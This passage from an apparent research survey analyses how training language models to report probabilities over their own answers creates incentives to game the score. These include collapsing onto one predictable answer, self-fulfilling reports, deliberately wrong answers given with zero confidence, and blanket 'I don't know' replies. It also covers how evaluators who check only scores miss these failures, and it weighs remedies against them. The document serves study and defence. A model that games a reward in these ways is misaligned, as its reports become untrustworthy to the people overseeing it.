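| GRPO without the division | 0.2 | 3.6 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.2 | 4.0 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.5 | 3.8 | 67% |

RLOO compares each reward with the mean of the others in the group, and PPO compares it with a learned estimate. Neither divides by the standard deviation. In the simulation, GRPO drove every category to 1% or 99%. Such a total collapse should produce a gap of about 24 points when the true rates are spread evenly. Accuracy hardly changed because it depends only on which side of 50% a report falls, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would miss the failure. Clipping, which limits the size of each update in practical versions of these algorithms, made no material difference.

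Bereket and Leskovec analysed the Brier reward but did not train with it. Ye and colleagues did so in 2026, and extended the theory to any number of answers. In large groups, the model trains towards

q̃(k) ∝ q(k)/(σₖ + ε),

where σₖ is the standard deviation of the reports' scores when answer k occurs. This equals q only if every σₖ is the same. With several answers the distortion can flatten a report or move probability between answers, though it always sharpens when the likelier answers have the smaller σₖ.

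The running example meets that condition. Suppose a model reports (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with small variations of equal size in every direction, and trains on the quadratic rule. The three standard deviations of the score are in the ratio 0.62 to 0.88 to 0.99, so the model trains towards about (0.60, 0.25, 0.15). Repeating the calculation from each new report leads to "A 100%". The constant ε stops this drift only once the scores vary so little that ε dominates the denominator.

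In their own test, Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, with and without the division and had it forecast world events. Under a Brier reward, the Brier penalty at the end of training was 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. Under a logarithmic reward, it was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. Accuracy did not differ significantly under either reward. Part of the gap under the Brier reward comes from unreadable forecasts, since there were 121 with the division and 3 without it, but a comparison of only the readable forecasts also favoured dropping the division. The reports trained with the division were too sharp, as the two-answer theory predicts.

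The simplest remedy is to drop the division, which leaves the scoring rule's optimum unchanged. Bereket and Leskovec observe that one could also train on estimated probabilities instead of single outcomes, but only with reliable estimates in advance. Most forecasters lack such estimates, but for a model's answers, repeated sampling from a frozen copy can provide them. If the reward compares each report with the frequencies from many recorded answers, little randomness remains in the outcome, and the division mainly changes how much weight each question gets.

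## Incentives when the model also controls the answers

Without a frozen copy of the model, a developer scores each report against answers from the model in training. Unlike the stored answers in the previous section, these answers are a *moving target* because training can change them. The model can therefore raise its score either by reporting its answers more accurately or by giving answers that are easier to predict.

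For an answer distribution q, the expected score of report p is G(q) − d(p, q), the best achievable expected score minus the divergence. G(q) is constant when the answer distribution is fixed, but training can increase it when the model also controls its answers. Under the quadratic rule, G(q) is Σ q(j)², so a model that reports accurately scores 1/3 on average if it gives three answers equally often, 0.38 in the running example of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and 1 if it always gives the same answer. Under the logarithmic rule, these scores are −1.10, −1.03 and 0.

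Every other strictly proper rule has the same problem. Strict propriety requires a strictly convex G, which reaches its maximum only where one answer has probability 1. Adding a bonus for particular answers can change which answer scores highest when given with certainty, but G stays strictly convex. A rule that gave every accurate report the same expected score would need a constant G, and the formula for S would then give every inaccurate report that score too.

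### Accurate at every step

Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and reports those probabilities exactly. Under the quadratic rule, the answers then score 0.62, 0.22 and 0.02, so training on the score makes A more common. The table shows the effect of repeating a simple update that multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of its score and rescales the results to sum to one. After every update, the model reports its new distribution exactly.

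| Updates | A | B | C | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.617 | 0.248 | 0.135 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.784 | 0.151 | 0.066 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.931 | 0.051 | 0.019 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.988 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.98 |

The divergence is zero in every row, so an evaluator who checked only whether reports matched answers would find nothing wrong while B and C disappeared. If the model starts with three equally likely answers, all three score the same and the average update leaves their probabilities unchanged. But chance differences between samples soon favour one answer, and the other two then disappear in the same way.

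Because Σ q(j)² is the chance that two independent answers match, a model that reports its probabilities accurately gets exactly the same average reward as it would if the developer rewarded it whenever two of its answers matched. Researchers have trained models on similar rewards. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) derives the best policies for several rewards computed from a model's own certainty, and all of them make the answers the model already favoured more likely. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes the same outcome for rewards based on agreement between samples. Training collapses the model onto its initial majority answer, and if that answer is wrong, the correct one can vanish from the samples early in training. These methods reward the answers directly and involve no self-reports, so they are evidence about how strong the incentive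 is when the reward shapes the answers. Whether a reward for self-reports also shapes the answers depends on how the developer sets up the training.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The calculation above assumes that the model fully controls its answers. Oesterheld, Treutlein, Cooper and Hudson study the general case, in which a forecast has some influence on the outcome. Let f(p) be the distribution of outcomes that results from announcing forecast p. A forecast is *performatively optimal* if it maximises S(p, f(p)), the expected score with that influence included. It is a *fixed point* if f(p) = p, so that it is still accurate after the announcement. At least one fixed point exists whenever f is continuous.

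In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers see the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability of x, the real probability becomes

x − 1.5·(x − 0.1)(x − 0.6)(x − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are therefore fixed points, and they score 0.82, 0.52 and 0.82 under the quadratic score. The highest score, 0.892, comes from announcing 100%. That forecast helps to cause the run, but it is still inaccurate because the real probability becomes 94.6%.

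The slope of the expected score explains why accuracy loses. For a smooth rule it is

G″(p)·(f(p) − p) + f′(p)ᵀ·G′(p).

The left-hand term pushes the forecast towards accuracy, and the right-hand term pushes it towards values that make the outcome more predictable. At a fixed point, the left-hand term is zero. A slight exaggeration there adds almost nothing to the loss, which grows with the square of the error, while the gain from influencing the outcome grows in proportion to the exaggeration. An accurate forecast can therefore be optimal only if that gain is also zero.

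Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the scoring rule is smooth and f is drawn at random from a sufficiently varied family of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no forecast is both optimal and a fixed point. The theorem covers only forecasts that give every outcome a nonzero probability, so it does not rule out an optimal forecast that is accurate and completely certain.

They also find that a fixed point that is a weighted average of others never has the highest score among them, which is why 60% does worse than 10% and 90% in the bank example. A model with full control of its answers can make any report come true, so every distribution is a fixed point. The only distributions that are not averages of others are those that put all the probability on one answer, so the collapse in the table above is a special case of this result.

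### Partial influence and the size of the error

Suppose a model reports probabilities for its possible answers and then answers in the same conversation. Without the report, its answer distribution would be (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Having the report in context moves that distribution a fraction α of the way towards the reported one. The table gives the report with the highest expected quadratic score. The error is the Euclidean distance between the report and the resulting answer distribution.

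| α | Best report | Resulting answers | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0 |
| 0.2 | (0.556, 0.289, 0.156) | (0.511, 0.298, 0.191) | 0.058 |
| 0.4 | (0.80, 0.20, 0) | (0.62, 0.26, 0.12) | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.75, 0.15, 0.10) | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) | 0.12 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |

The report is least accurate when the influence is moderate. With full influence it is accurate again, but only because the model always answers A. In simulations with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues also found that errors rose and then fell as influence increased, peaking at an influence of about one half.

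Their bound on the error of an optimal report is

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ L·‖G′(p)‖/γ,

where L is the most that the outcome distribution can move per unit of movement in the report, and γ is the smallest curvature of G at p. (Here G′ counts only changes that keep the total probability at one.) The rule must be strictly proper, and G, its gradient and f must all be differentiable at p. For the quadratic rule with k answers, the right-hand side becomes L times the distance from p to the uniform distribution, which is at most L·√((k − 1)/k). In the row for α = 0.2, the bound is 0.058, exactly the error shown. If L is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the optimal report lies within the same bound divided by 1 − L. If L is 1 or more, no useful limit on that distance holds in general.

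For forecasts with two outcomes, a developer who knows L can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues construct exponential rules that do this, but these rules penalize errors extremely unevenly. A model could lose vastly more for a small error near a true probability of 2/3 than for the same error near 1/2, so it might learn to report some probabilities well and others badly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this accuracy guarantee has the same defect.

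With three or more outcomes, even that option is unavailable. For any given L, no proper rule can guarantee an error below a certain positive level, and for small L this level grows at least in proportion to L. The proof uses the contour lines of G, along which the best expected score is constant. It constructs an f that rewards sliding the report sideways along a contour by moving the outcomes towards higher values of G. This construction needs at least three outcomes because with two there is no sideways direction. Scoring each answer as a separate yes-or-no forecast does not avoid the problem, because a sum of proper scores is itself a proper score and the theorem still applies. The impossibility result therefore covers any self-report over three or more answers if the report can influence the answers in arbitrary ways.

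In simulations with five outcomes and the quadratic rule, Oesterheld and colleagues drew 1,000 random linear functions and solved 948 of them. The optimal report had an average error of 0.100, about the error from wrongly shifting seven percentage points from one answer to another. Because the functions were random, these results don't show how strongly reports influence a real model's answers, which has to be measured.

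### One conversation or two

These theorems apply most directly when the model gives its answer after the report in the same conversation. The report is then part of the model's input, so writing "A 80%" may make the model answer A more often.

If the model gives its report in a separate conversation, it doesn't see the report when it answers the object question. With the weights held constant, f therefore doesn't depend on the report, and the accurate report is optimal. Reports and answers are connected only through training, because both come from the same weights.

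Asking for the report and the answer in one conversation also lets the model earn a perfect score without changing how often it gives each answer. Suppose the model learns to choose its answer before reporting, so that it reports "A 100%" in half of its conversations, "B 100%" in 30% and "C 100%" in 20%, and then always gives the answer it announced. Every report comes true and scores 1. But the model still answers A only half the time when asked the object question alone, so each report is badly wrong about the answer distribution. A developer can prevent this by scoring every report against answers from fresh conversations that contain only the object question.

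### RLCR: choosing an answer and a confidence

Researchers have studied the joint choice of answer and report most closely for correctness confidence. In RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the method of *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a model reasons, gives an answer and then states a confidence c that the answer is right. It receives

1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right, and −c² if it is wrong.

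The reward is one point for a correct answer minus a Brier penalty on the stated confidence c. If the answer has probability r of being right, the expected reward is highest at c = r, where it equals r − r(1 − r) = r². Since r² rises with r, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately.

This arrangement fails under the logarithmic penalty because the expected reward for an honest report is r + r·ln r + (1 − r)·ln(1 − r), which at first falls as r rises from zero.

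| Chance of being right | Expected reward, Brier | Expected reward, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the logarithmic penalty, a model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.19. It could get 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. The deliberately wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever the best answer's chance of being right is below about 65%.

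*Beyond Binary Rewards* proves a general condition for removing the incentive to fail on purpose. The reward for correctness must be at least as large as the maximum gap, across all stated confidences, found by subtracting the penalty for a wrong answer from the penalty for a right one. For the Brier penalty, this gap is 1 − 2c, where c is the stated confidence. It never exceeds 1, so a reward of one point is just enough. For the logarithmic penalty, the gap has no upper limit. If the developer clips stated confidences to between 1% and 99%, the gap is at most 4.6, and a correctness reward of that size would remove the incentive. Without any reward for correctness, even the Brier penalty scores a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence as highly as a correct answer given with full confidence.

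RLCR reached 62.1% accuracy on a version of the HotpotQA question set, compared with 63.0% for reinforcement learning on correctness alone. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points with RLCR and 37 without it. On six question sets that the models had not trained on, the gap was 21 points with RLCR and 46 without it. The calibration reward therefore lowered accuracy only slightly, but it improved calibration less on new kinds of question.

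RLCR also narrows the range of answers, by design. If A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being right, they earn 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04 on average. A model that gives them in those proportions earns 0.16 on average, while one that always answers A earns 0.25. RLCR favors A because A is the most likely to be right. A score for self-reports doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so a model can earn the maximum by always giving the same wrong answer and reporting that it always gives that answer.

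### Several answers with a confidence for each

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends RLCR to lists. The model writes K answers, each with a confidence, and its reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier penalty over the list. If the confidences are accurate, the expected reward rises with each answer's chance of being right, so the best list contains the K answers most likely to be right. The reward is zero if the list repeats an answer. This rule prevents the collapse onto one answer within a list, but the model can still write the same list every time.

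Qwen3-8B was trained to write lists of three answers and compared with a model trained to give single answers, both with rewards for correctness alone. The comparison used DDXPlus, a set of medical cases in which several diagnoses can be acceptable. Thirty single answers to a case contained about four different diagnoses on average, while ten lists of three contained about eight. The difference suggests how much variety is lost when a model is trained to give one best answer.

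The next table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The top-answer columns use the answer the model listed first. For the whole list, Puri and colleagues compared the stated chance that at least one answer was right with how often at least one was.

| Training | DDXPlus, top answer | DDXPlus, whole list | HotpotQA, top answer | HotpotQA, whole list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
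| One answer, correctness only | 34 | – | 48 | – |
| One answer, RLCR | 2 | – | 13 | – |
| Three answers, correctness only | 16 | 13 | 38 | 47 |
| Three answers, RLCR | 1 | 2 | 31 | 44 |

The multi-answer version of RLCR worked very well on DDXPlus, but on HotpotQA it barely improved on training without a calibration reward and did much worse than single-answer RLCR. Puri and colleagues had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each HotpotQA question, so fewer than 30% of the model's answer lists contained the right answer. Accurate confidences should therefore usually have added up to well under 100%. The model still strongly tended to make them add up to 100%, and trying other reports during training did not change this. The reward rules may have contributed, since they cancelled the reward for totals above 100% but added no penalty for totals that were too high but within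 that limit.

The size of the penalty for overconfidence may also matter. Suppose each of three answers has a 9% chance of being right, and the model states 40%, 30% and 30%. This lowers its expected reward by only about 0.06 compared with stating 9% for each, while a right answer earns a full point. The reward therefore favors the lower numbers only weakly, and the model rarely writes them.

The same habit of making listed probabilities add up to 100% could make self-reports less accurate. A model's probabilities over all its possible answers add up to 100%, but those of the three it lists may add up to less. If the model gives other answers 40% of the time, spreading 100% over those three overstates their combined probability, which is 60%. Prompts for self-reports should therefore include an "other" category.

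### Comparing the possible remedies

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training language models for consistency between their outputs, including between a model's descriptions of itself and its behavior. One of their cases scores a model's stated chance of success against its success rate on repeated attempts at the same question. On this objective alone, a model that always fails and predicts 0% gets the best possible score. Pres and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, which they call "degenerate fixed points", and give the example of a model so cautious that it never makes a statement it could contradict.

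The next table gives the values of four objectives for possible results of training the model in the running example. Every column uses the quadratic rule, and the recorded answers come from the model before training. The last column subtracts a penalty equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new answer distribution from the old one.

| Result of training | Score on current answers | Score on recorded answers | Negative divergence from current answers | Score on current answers, with penalty |
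|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers unchanged, report accurate | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Always answers A, reports "A 100%" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Answers and report both (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Always answers A, reports (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.62 | 0.38 | −0.38 | −0.07 |

Without a remedy, even a model that always answers A but still reports its old distribution scores higher than the accurate model whose answers have not changed. None of the objectives gives the highest score to the accurate, unchanged model alone.

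### Freezing the target

Scoring reports against recorded answers removes the reward for collapse, because changes in the model's current answers no longer affect the score. This also means the score cannot detect those changes. The unchanged model and the model that now always answers A both score 0.38, as long as each reports the old distribution. Training can therefore produce a model that accurately reports its old answer distribution but not its current one. How far answers drift during such training has to be measured experimentally.

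A developer could record new answers after each round of training and use them in the next round. Because the answers are fixed before each round begins, no round rewards the model for making its answers more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse this procedure as repeated risk minimisation. If each round reaches its optimum, the new report equals f applied to the previous one, where f maps a report to the probability that results from it. The reports then converge on the single fixed point whenever L, the Lipschitz constant of f, is below 1.

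Reports can still drift towards an extreme if they influence the outcome strongly enough. In the bank example, a forecast of exactly 60% is a fixed point, but repeated updating from 59% leads down to 10%, and from 61% it leads up to 90%. Small errors grow because, near 60%, a change in the forecast produces a larger change in the outcome's probability. The objective itself does not favour 10% or 90%.

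### Blocking the gradient through the answers

Machine-learning software can treat a quantity as constant when it computes an update, even if the quantity depends on the model. Applying this *stop-gradient* to the answers removes the pull towards predictable outcomes and leaves only G″(p)·(f(p) − p), the pull towards accuracy. If G is curved in every direction, the update is zero only at fixed points, where f(p) = p.

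Training can still settle at many points, because an accurate report is a fixed point whatever the model's answers are. For example, a model that always answers A and reports "A 100%" has nothing left to correct. With the stop-gradient, training doesn't directly push the model toward this state or away from it. Where the model settles depends on its starting point and on side effects of the updates, which can change its answers because answers and reports share weights.

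For a language model, whether blocking the gradient through the answers works depends on the details of the training procedure. Reports are sampled text, so a developer would typically train them by reinforcement learning. The obvious way to block the gradient is to update the model only on the text of its reports, not its answers. This is enough if the answers come from separate conversations, because with the current weights the sampled report cannot have affected the answer used to score it.

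Blocking training updates on the answer text fails if the answer follows the report in the same conversation. Reports that shift the answer towards what they predict score higher, so training still makes those reports more common. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that such policy gradients lead back to performatively optimal forecasts, which maximise the expected score by taking into account their own influence on the outcome. They point to decoupled approval, a related reinforcement learning method that samples actions independently of the requests for feedback. Eliciting the report and the answer in separate conversations provides the same independence.

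Choices made outside the training run can also reintroduce the incentive. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of an automated search that keeps the training settings with the highest total score. Even if no single run rewards collapse, the search tends to select runs in which answers became more predictable. A developer who picks the best of several saved versions by score introduces the same bias. Comparing versions by divergence avoids this.

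### Rewarding the negative divergence

Because G(q) causes the problem, a developer could remove it from the reward, leaving −d(p, q). Every accurate report then gets a reward of zero, whether the model always gives the same answer or spreads its answers evenly.

The developer has to estimate the divergence from samples, and an uncorrected estimate restores part of the incentive to give predictable answers. Under the quadratic rule with N sampled answers, the estimate is too high by (1 − Σ q(j)²)/N on average, an excess that shrinks as the model's answers become more predictable. With one sample, the reward equals the ordinary quadratic score minus 1, so the incentive is as strong as it was under that score. With 16 samples, the model in the running example could still gain 0.039 by always giving the same answer. The unbiased estimate from pairs of answers removes this incentive exactly.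 The logarithmic rule has no exact correction, so some incentive to give predictable answers remains at every sample size.

Even an exact divergence does not determine whether the report or the answers should change. If the model reports (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) and answers with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), it can reduce the divergence to zero by changing either one to match the other. Pres and colleagues distinguish between *self-description*, which trains the description to match the behaviour, and *self-alignment*, which trains the behaviour to match the description. They suggest updating one at a time while holding the other constant. For self-reports, the answers should stay constant, which again requires the stop-gradient.

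If updates do change the answers, a model that reports imperfectly also gains by answering in ways that are easy to describe. A model that writes only multiples of 10% could avoid rounding loss by shifting its answer probabilities from (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) to exactly (0.80, 0.20, 0). A model that often confuses one question with another could give the same answer to all of them. In the extreme case, a model could reply "I don't know" every time and report that accurately, much like the overcautious model that worries Pres and colleagues.

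### Penalising changes in the answers

Another remedy is to keep the moving target and subtract λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new answer distribution q from the original distribution q₀. The penalty in the previous section applied to the text of reports, and this one applies to the answers. With the logarithmic rule and accurate reports, the objective becomes

(1 − λ)·Σ q(j) ln q(j) + λ·Σ q(j) ln q₀(j).

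If λ is 1 or less, the best policy is still to always give the answer that was originally most common. If λ is above 1, the best answer distribution is proportional to q₀(j)^(λ/(λ−1)), which is the same as sampling from the original distribution at temperature 1 − 1/λ. The penalty reduces the sharpening, but no finite λ eliminates it. In the running example, λ = 2 gives (0.658, 0.237, 0.105) and λ = 10 gives (0.519, 0.294, 0.187).

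Rare answers lose the largest share of their probability. At λ = 10, an answer that originally had a probability of one in a thousand becomes about half as frequent. If that answer is the leaked password from the earlier example, training has hidden some of the behaviour that the report was supposed to reveal.

The Kullback–Leibler penalty weights that developers commonly use may be far too small. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes a run that rewarded a model for low uncertainty about each token, with a penalty weight of 0.005. Performance still collapsed, with accuracy peaking at 16.0% after 70 steps and finishing at 12.7%, although the replies did not grow to the maximum length as they did in a run without the penalty. That reward differs from a score for self-reports, so the threshold of 1 does not carry over exactly, but there is little reason to expect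 a weight two hundred times smaller to be enough.

A developer can also reward variety directly. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* reports that an exploration bonus kept more correct answers among the samples and raised the chance that at least one of 32 was right, but lowered the accuracy of single answers. For self-reports, such a bonus would have to exactly offset the incentive towards certainty. If it were too large, it would make the answers too varied.

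As safeguards, Pres and colleagues propose combining consistency training with ordinary training that rewards helpful and specific replies, and adding a penalty for drifting from the original model. Rewarding helpfulness should stop a model from answering "I don't know" to everything. But it does not preserve the spread of answers, because rewarding the best reply encourages the model to always give the most promising one.

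Penalising changes works much better when the target is also fixed. The score then does not reward sharper answers, so the penalty only has to limit side effects. In the running example, any positive weight makes the unchanged model with an accurate report the single best result, because always answering A now adds a penalty of 0.69λ without improving the rest of the score. The penalty is still weak for rare answers. Losing an answer with a probability of one in a thousand adds only about 0.001λ, which is too little to stop it from disappearing by accident.

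## What happens to a model's answers when it is trained to predict them

Scoring a model's reports against recorded answers removes the reward for becoming predictable, but updates to the shared weights can still change the answers. This side effect is called *behavioural drift*, and it can result in reports that accurately describe how the model answered before training but not how it answers now.

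An evaluator who looks only at scores can think a model's reports have improved when its answers have in fact drifted away from them. Suppose that after training a model reports its original distribution, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), but its answers now follow (0.6, 0.25, 0.15). The report matches the distribution of the recorded answers exactly and has an average quadratic score of 0.38 against them. Against new answers its quadratic divergence is 0.015, yet its average score rises to 0.43 because the answers have become easier to predict.

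### Four models trained on their own record

Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour and then measured that behaviour again. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The behaviour was the models' answers to 151 categories of yes-or-no questions, written by language models for Anthropic. In each category, "yes" affirms a trait on some questions and "no" affirms it on others. The *acquiescence gap* is how much more often a model affirms the trait when the affirming answer is "yes" than when it is "no". For example, a model that affirms a trait 70% of the time when the affirming answer is "yes", and 40% when it is "no", has a gap of 0.3. Models have similar raw rates of agreement but different gaps, so general knowledge of AI systems helps little in predicting a model's gap.

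Each training prompt showed several questions of one type, without naming the category, and the model had to predict how many of 100 such questions it would answer yes to. The label was its measured rate, written as a number such as "83". The table gives correlations between predicted and measured gaps on 40 categories not used in training.

| Model | Drift in the gap | Before training, own behaviour | After training, original behaviour | After training, own new behaviour |
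|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.269 | 0.463 | 0.736 | 0.934 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.117 | 0.762 | 0.949 | 0.851 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.051 | 0.761 | 0.942 | 0.949 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.042 | −0.173 | 0.713 | 0.719 |

After training, every model predicted its own gap better, and all the gaps had changed, Llama's by about 27 percentage points. The two "after" columns differ more for the models that changed more. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that hasn't changed behaves the same before and after training.

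It is less clear whether the reports describe a model's old or new behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar write that Llama's reports partly describe its old behaviour, but in their table the reports fit its new behaviour better (0.934 against 0.736). Swapping those two figures would make the table agree with the text, so Llama's result is uncertain. Qwen's reports fit its old behaviour better. Gemma's and DeepSeek's behaviour changed too little to tell.

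These correlations also can't show whether the stated rates are right. If a model's gap fell by 27 points in every category while its reports stayed the same, the correlation would not change.

### When behaviour becomes more typical

Predictions can also improve because training makes the behaviour easier to predict. To check for this, Blandfort and Pawar predicted the model's behaviour from the average measured behaviour of other models alone. If these predictions also improve after training, the model has become more like the others. The table shows changes in correlation on DiscrimEval, a test of demographic bias that was not part of the training.

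| Model | Change for self-reports | Change for other models' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.218 | 0.126 | 0.092 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.408 | 0.119 | 0.289 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.113 | 0.049 | 0.065 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.040 | −0.095 | 0.135 |

The subtraction removes more than half of Llama's apparent gain, though it is a crude correction because correlations aren't additive. DeepSeek's self-reports barely improved, but it has the second-largest difference because its behaviour became less typical.

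Blandfort and Pawar also tried labels that gave only how the model differed from other models, such as "−17" for a rate 17 points below their average. On DiscrimEval, these labels raised Gemma's difference to 0.403 but lowered DeepSeek's to −0.042. Neither kind of label produced consistent gains across the other evaluations.

### Gains stay at the level of abstraction trained

A third set of labels followed the method of Binder and colleagues. Each of the 30,000 examples paired one prompt with a question about a property of the model's reply, such as its second word. The table compares accuracy on that task with the correlation between self-reported and measured rates, averaged over several behavioural tests.

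| Model | Single replies, before → after | Rates, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

The models became much better at predicting single replies but hardly better at stating rates. Training on rates improved some self-reported rates, but gave no consistent gain when the models saw the exact test questions before predicting. The one large exception was Gemma on PropensityBench, a test of harmful behaviour by agents, where the correlation rose from 0.12 to 0.72.

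Training worked best when self-reports concerned a single prompt, as a self-report about one object question does. But a model that learned to state the distribution of its answers to a single prompt accurately would not necessarily be able to predict how often it misbehaves across a whole class of situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest comparing a model's prediction for a whole set of questions with the average of its predictions for each one. If the average is more accurate, the model has difficulty combining information about single questions.

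### Training explanations while holding the answers in place

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that reports trained on old behaviour can nevertheless follow new behaviour. Their models learned to say how an answer would change if a particular piece of the prompt, the cue, were removed. To make the labels, the researchers ran the original model with and without the cue. If it answered A with a hint and B without it, the correct explanation was that the answer would change to B. The training loss was

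E[−ln p(e | q)] + λ·E[KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))],

where e is the recorded explanation for question q, y is an answer to an ordinary prompt x, and p₀ and p are the probabilities from the original model and the model in training. The logarithm teaches the explanations, and the Kullback–Leibler term, weighted by λ, penalises changes in the answers.

This penalty measures the divergence of the old answers from the new, the reverse of the penalty in the previous section. The direction matters for rare answers. If an answer's probability falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, Guo and colleagues' penalty is about 0.006λ and the other is about 0.001λ. If the probability falls to zero, their penalty becomes infinite, while the other stays near 0.001λ.

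The researchers trained all the weights of the main model, Qwen3-8B. Its answers still drifted with λ = 1. The researchers then compared its explanations with both its original and its new behaviour. The last column covers only the cases where the original and new behaviour required different explanations.

| Task | Cue | Disagreements resolved in favour of current behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | A hint naming one option | 79% |
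| Moral verdicts on Reddit stories | A system prompt framing the story | 82% |
| Refusing or complying with requests | A system prompt giving the user's role | 63% |

On the exam questions, the explanations matched the model's current behaviour about 88% of the time and its original behaviour 78.5% of the time, although every label came from the original behaviour. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the original behaviour better than the current behaviour, and the answers drifted further. Near the end of training, the model trained with the penalty gave its original answers, both with and without the hint, on about 86% of examples, compared with about 54% for the model trained without the penalty.

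Guo and colleagues checked whether the new behaviour was just easier to explain. They trained a copy of the original Qwen on the new behaviour, and its explanations matched that behaviour 78.5% of the time, compared with 88% for the model explaining itself. They also copied internal activations from one prompt into another and measured how the answer and the explanation changed. The two changes had a correlation of 0.89 across positions in the network with the penalty, 0.53 without it, and 0.20 before any training. This suggests that the model had come to use much of the same computation for its explanations as for its answers.

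### When explanations follow the new behaviour

The effect appeared once λ reached about 0.005 and persisted at larger values. Guo and colleagues hypothesize that the labels have to stay broadly true of the current model throughout training. To test this, they generated new labels at every step and controlled the share that agreed with the current model's behaviour. When at least 70% agreed, the explanations followed the current model. At 60% or less, the explanations' accuracy collapsed, whether measured against the old behaviour or the new. The answers stayed about equally far from the original ones throughout, so agreement with the labels mattered more than closeness to the starting model.

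A Qwen model trained entirely on Llama 3.1 8B's labels still described its own behaviour more accurately than it described Llama's or the original Qwen's, even though Llama's explanations agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples. But using Llama's labels lowered the trained model's accuracy on its own behaviour from 88% to 69%.

Two results don't fit the hypothesis. Raising the learning rate made the answers drift much further, which should have eliminated the explanations' preference for current behaviour, but the preference grew. LoRA adapters with few trainable weights caused less drift than full fine-tuning, which should have made the preference more likely to appear, but it appeared only with larger adapters (rank 96 and above). Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain when this preference appears.

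### How far the two results agree

Guo and colleagues' models trained without a penalty described their earlier behaviour, as Qwen did in Blandfort and Pawar's study. That study describes no such penalty, so it has no counterpart to Guo and colleagues' results with one. The prompts also differ. A question about removing a hint contains the object question, as in Binder's experiments, but a question about 100 similar items shows only a few of them. Explanations should therefore follow changes in the model's behaviour more easily than predicted rates do.

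Self-reports resemble the explanations in this respect, because their prompts also contain the object question. But a self-report gives probabilities for several answers, not just one answer as an explanation does. If a model's probability of answering A without the hint rose from 0.6 to 0.9, A would still be its most common answer and the usual explanation would not change, but a self-report of 60% would now be 30 points too low. Guo and colleagues' result makes it plausible that stated probabilities could follow drift, but they didn't test this.

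Their evidence against collapse has a similar gap, because it shows only that each type of behaviour kept roughly its original share across the test set. Suppose a model answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on each of 100 questions. If after training it always answers A on 50 of them, B on 30 and C on 20, the overall shares are unchanged, but the model no longer varies its answer to any question. Detecting this requires sampling several answers to the same question.

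### A target that cannot move

In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in reports about a model's internals. They trained models to state how active a particular neuron was while reading a given word, using values recorded before training. The reports were slightly closer to the recorded values than to the current ones overall, but reports about late layers were closer to the current values. Tang and colleagues suggest that neuron readings are too unlike ordinary text for the reports to follow current values as Guo and colleagues' explanations did. Their use of LoRA may also have contributed, given the adapter results above.

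The researchers also tried preventing drift by switching the adapter off while the model read the text and on while it answered the question about the neuron, so that the activations could not change. The model's reports still matched natural activations about as well as before, but when the researchers set a neuron to an arbitrary value, the reports were unrelated to that value. The models had learned to guess the activation from other clues.

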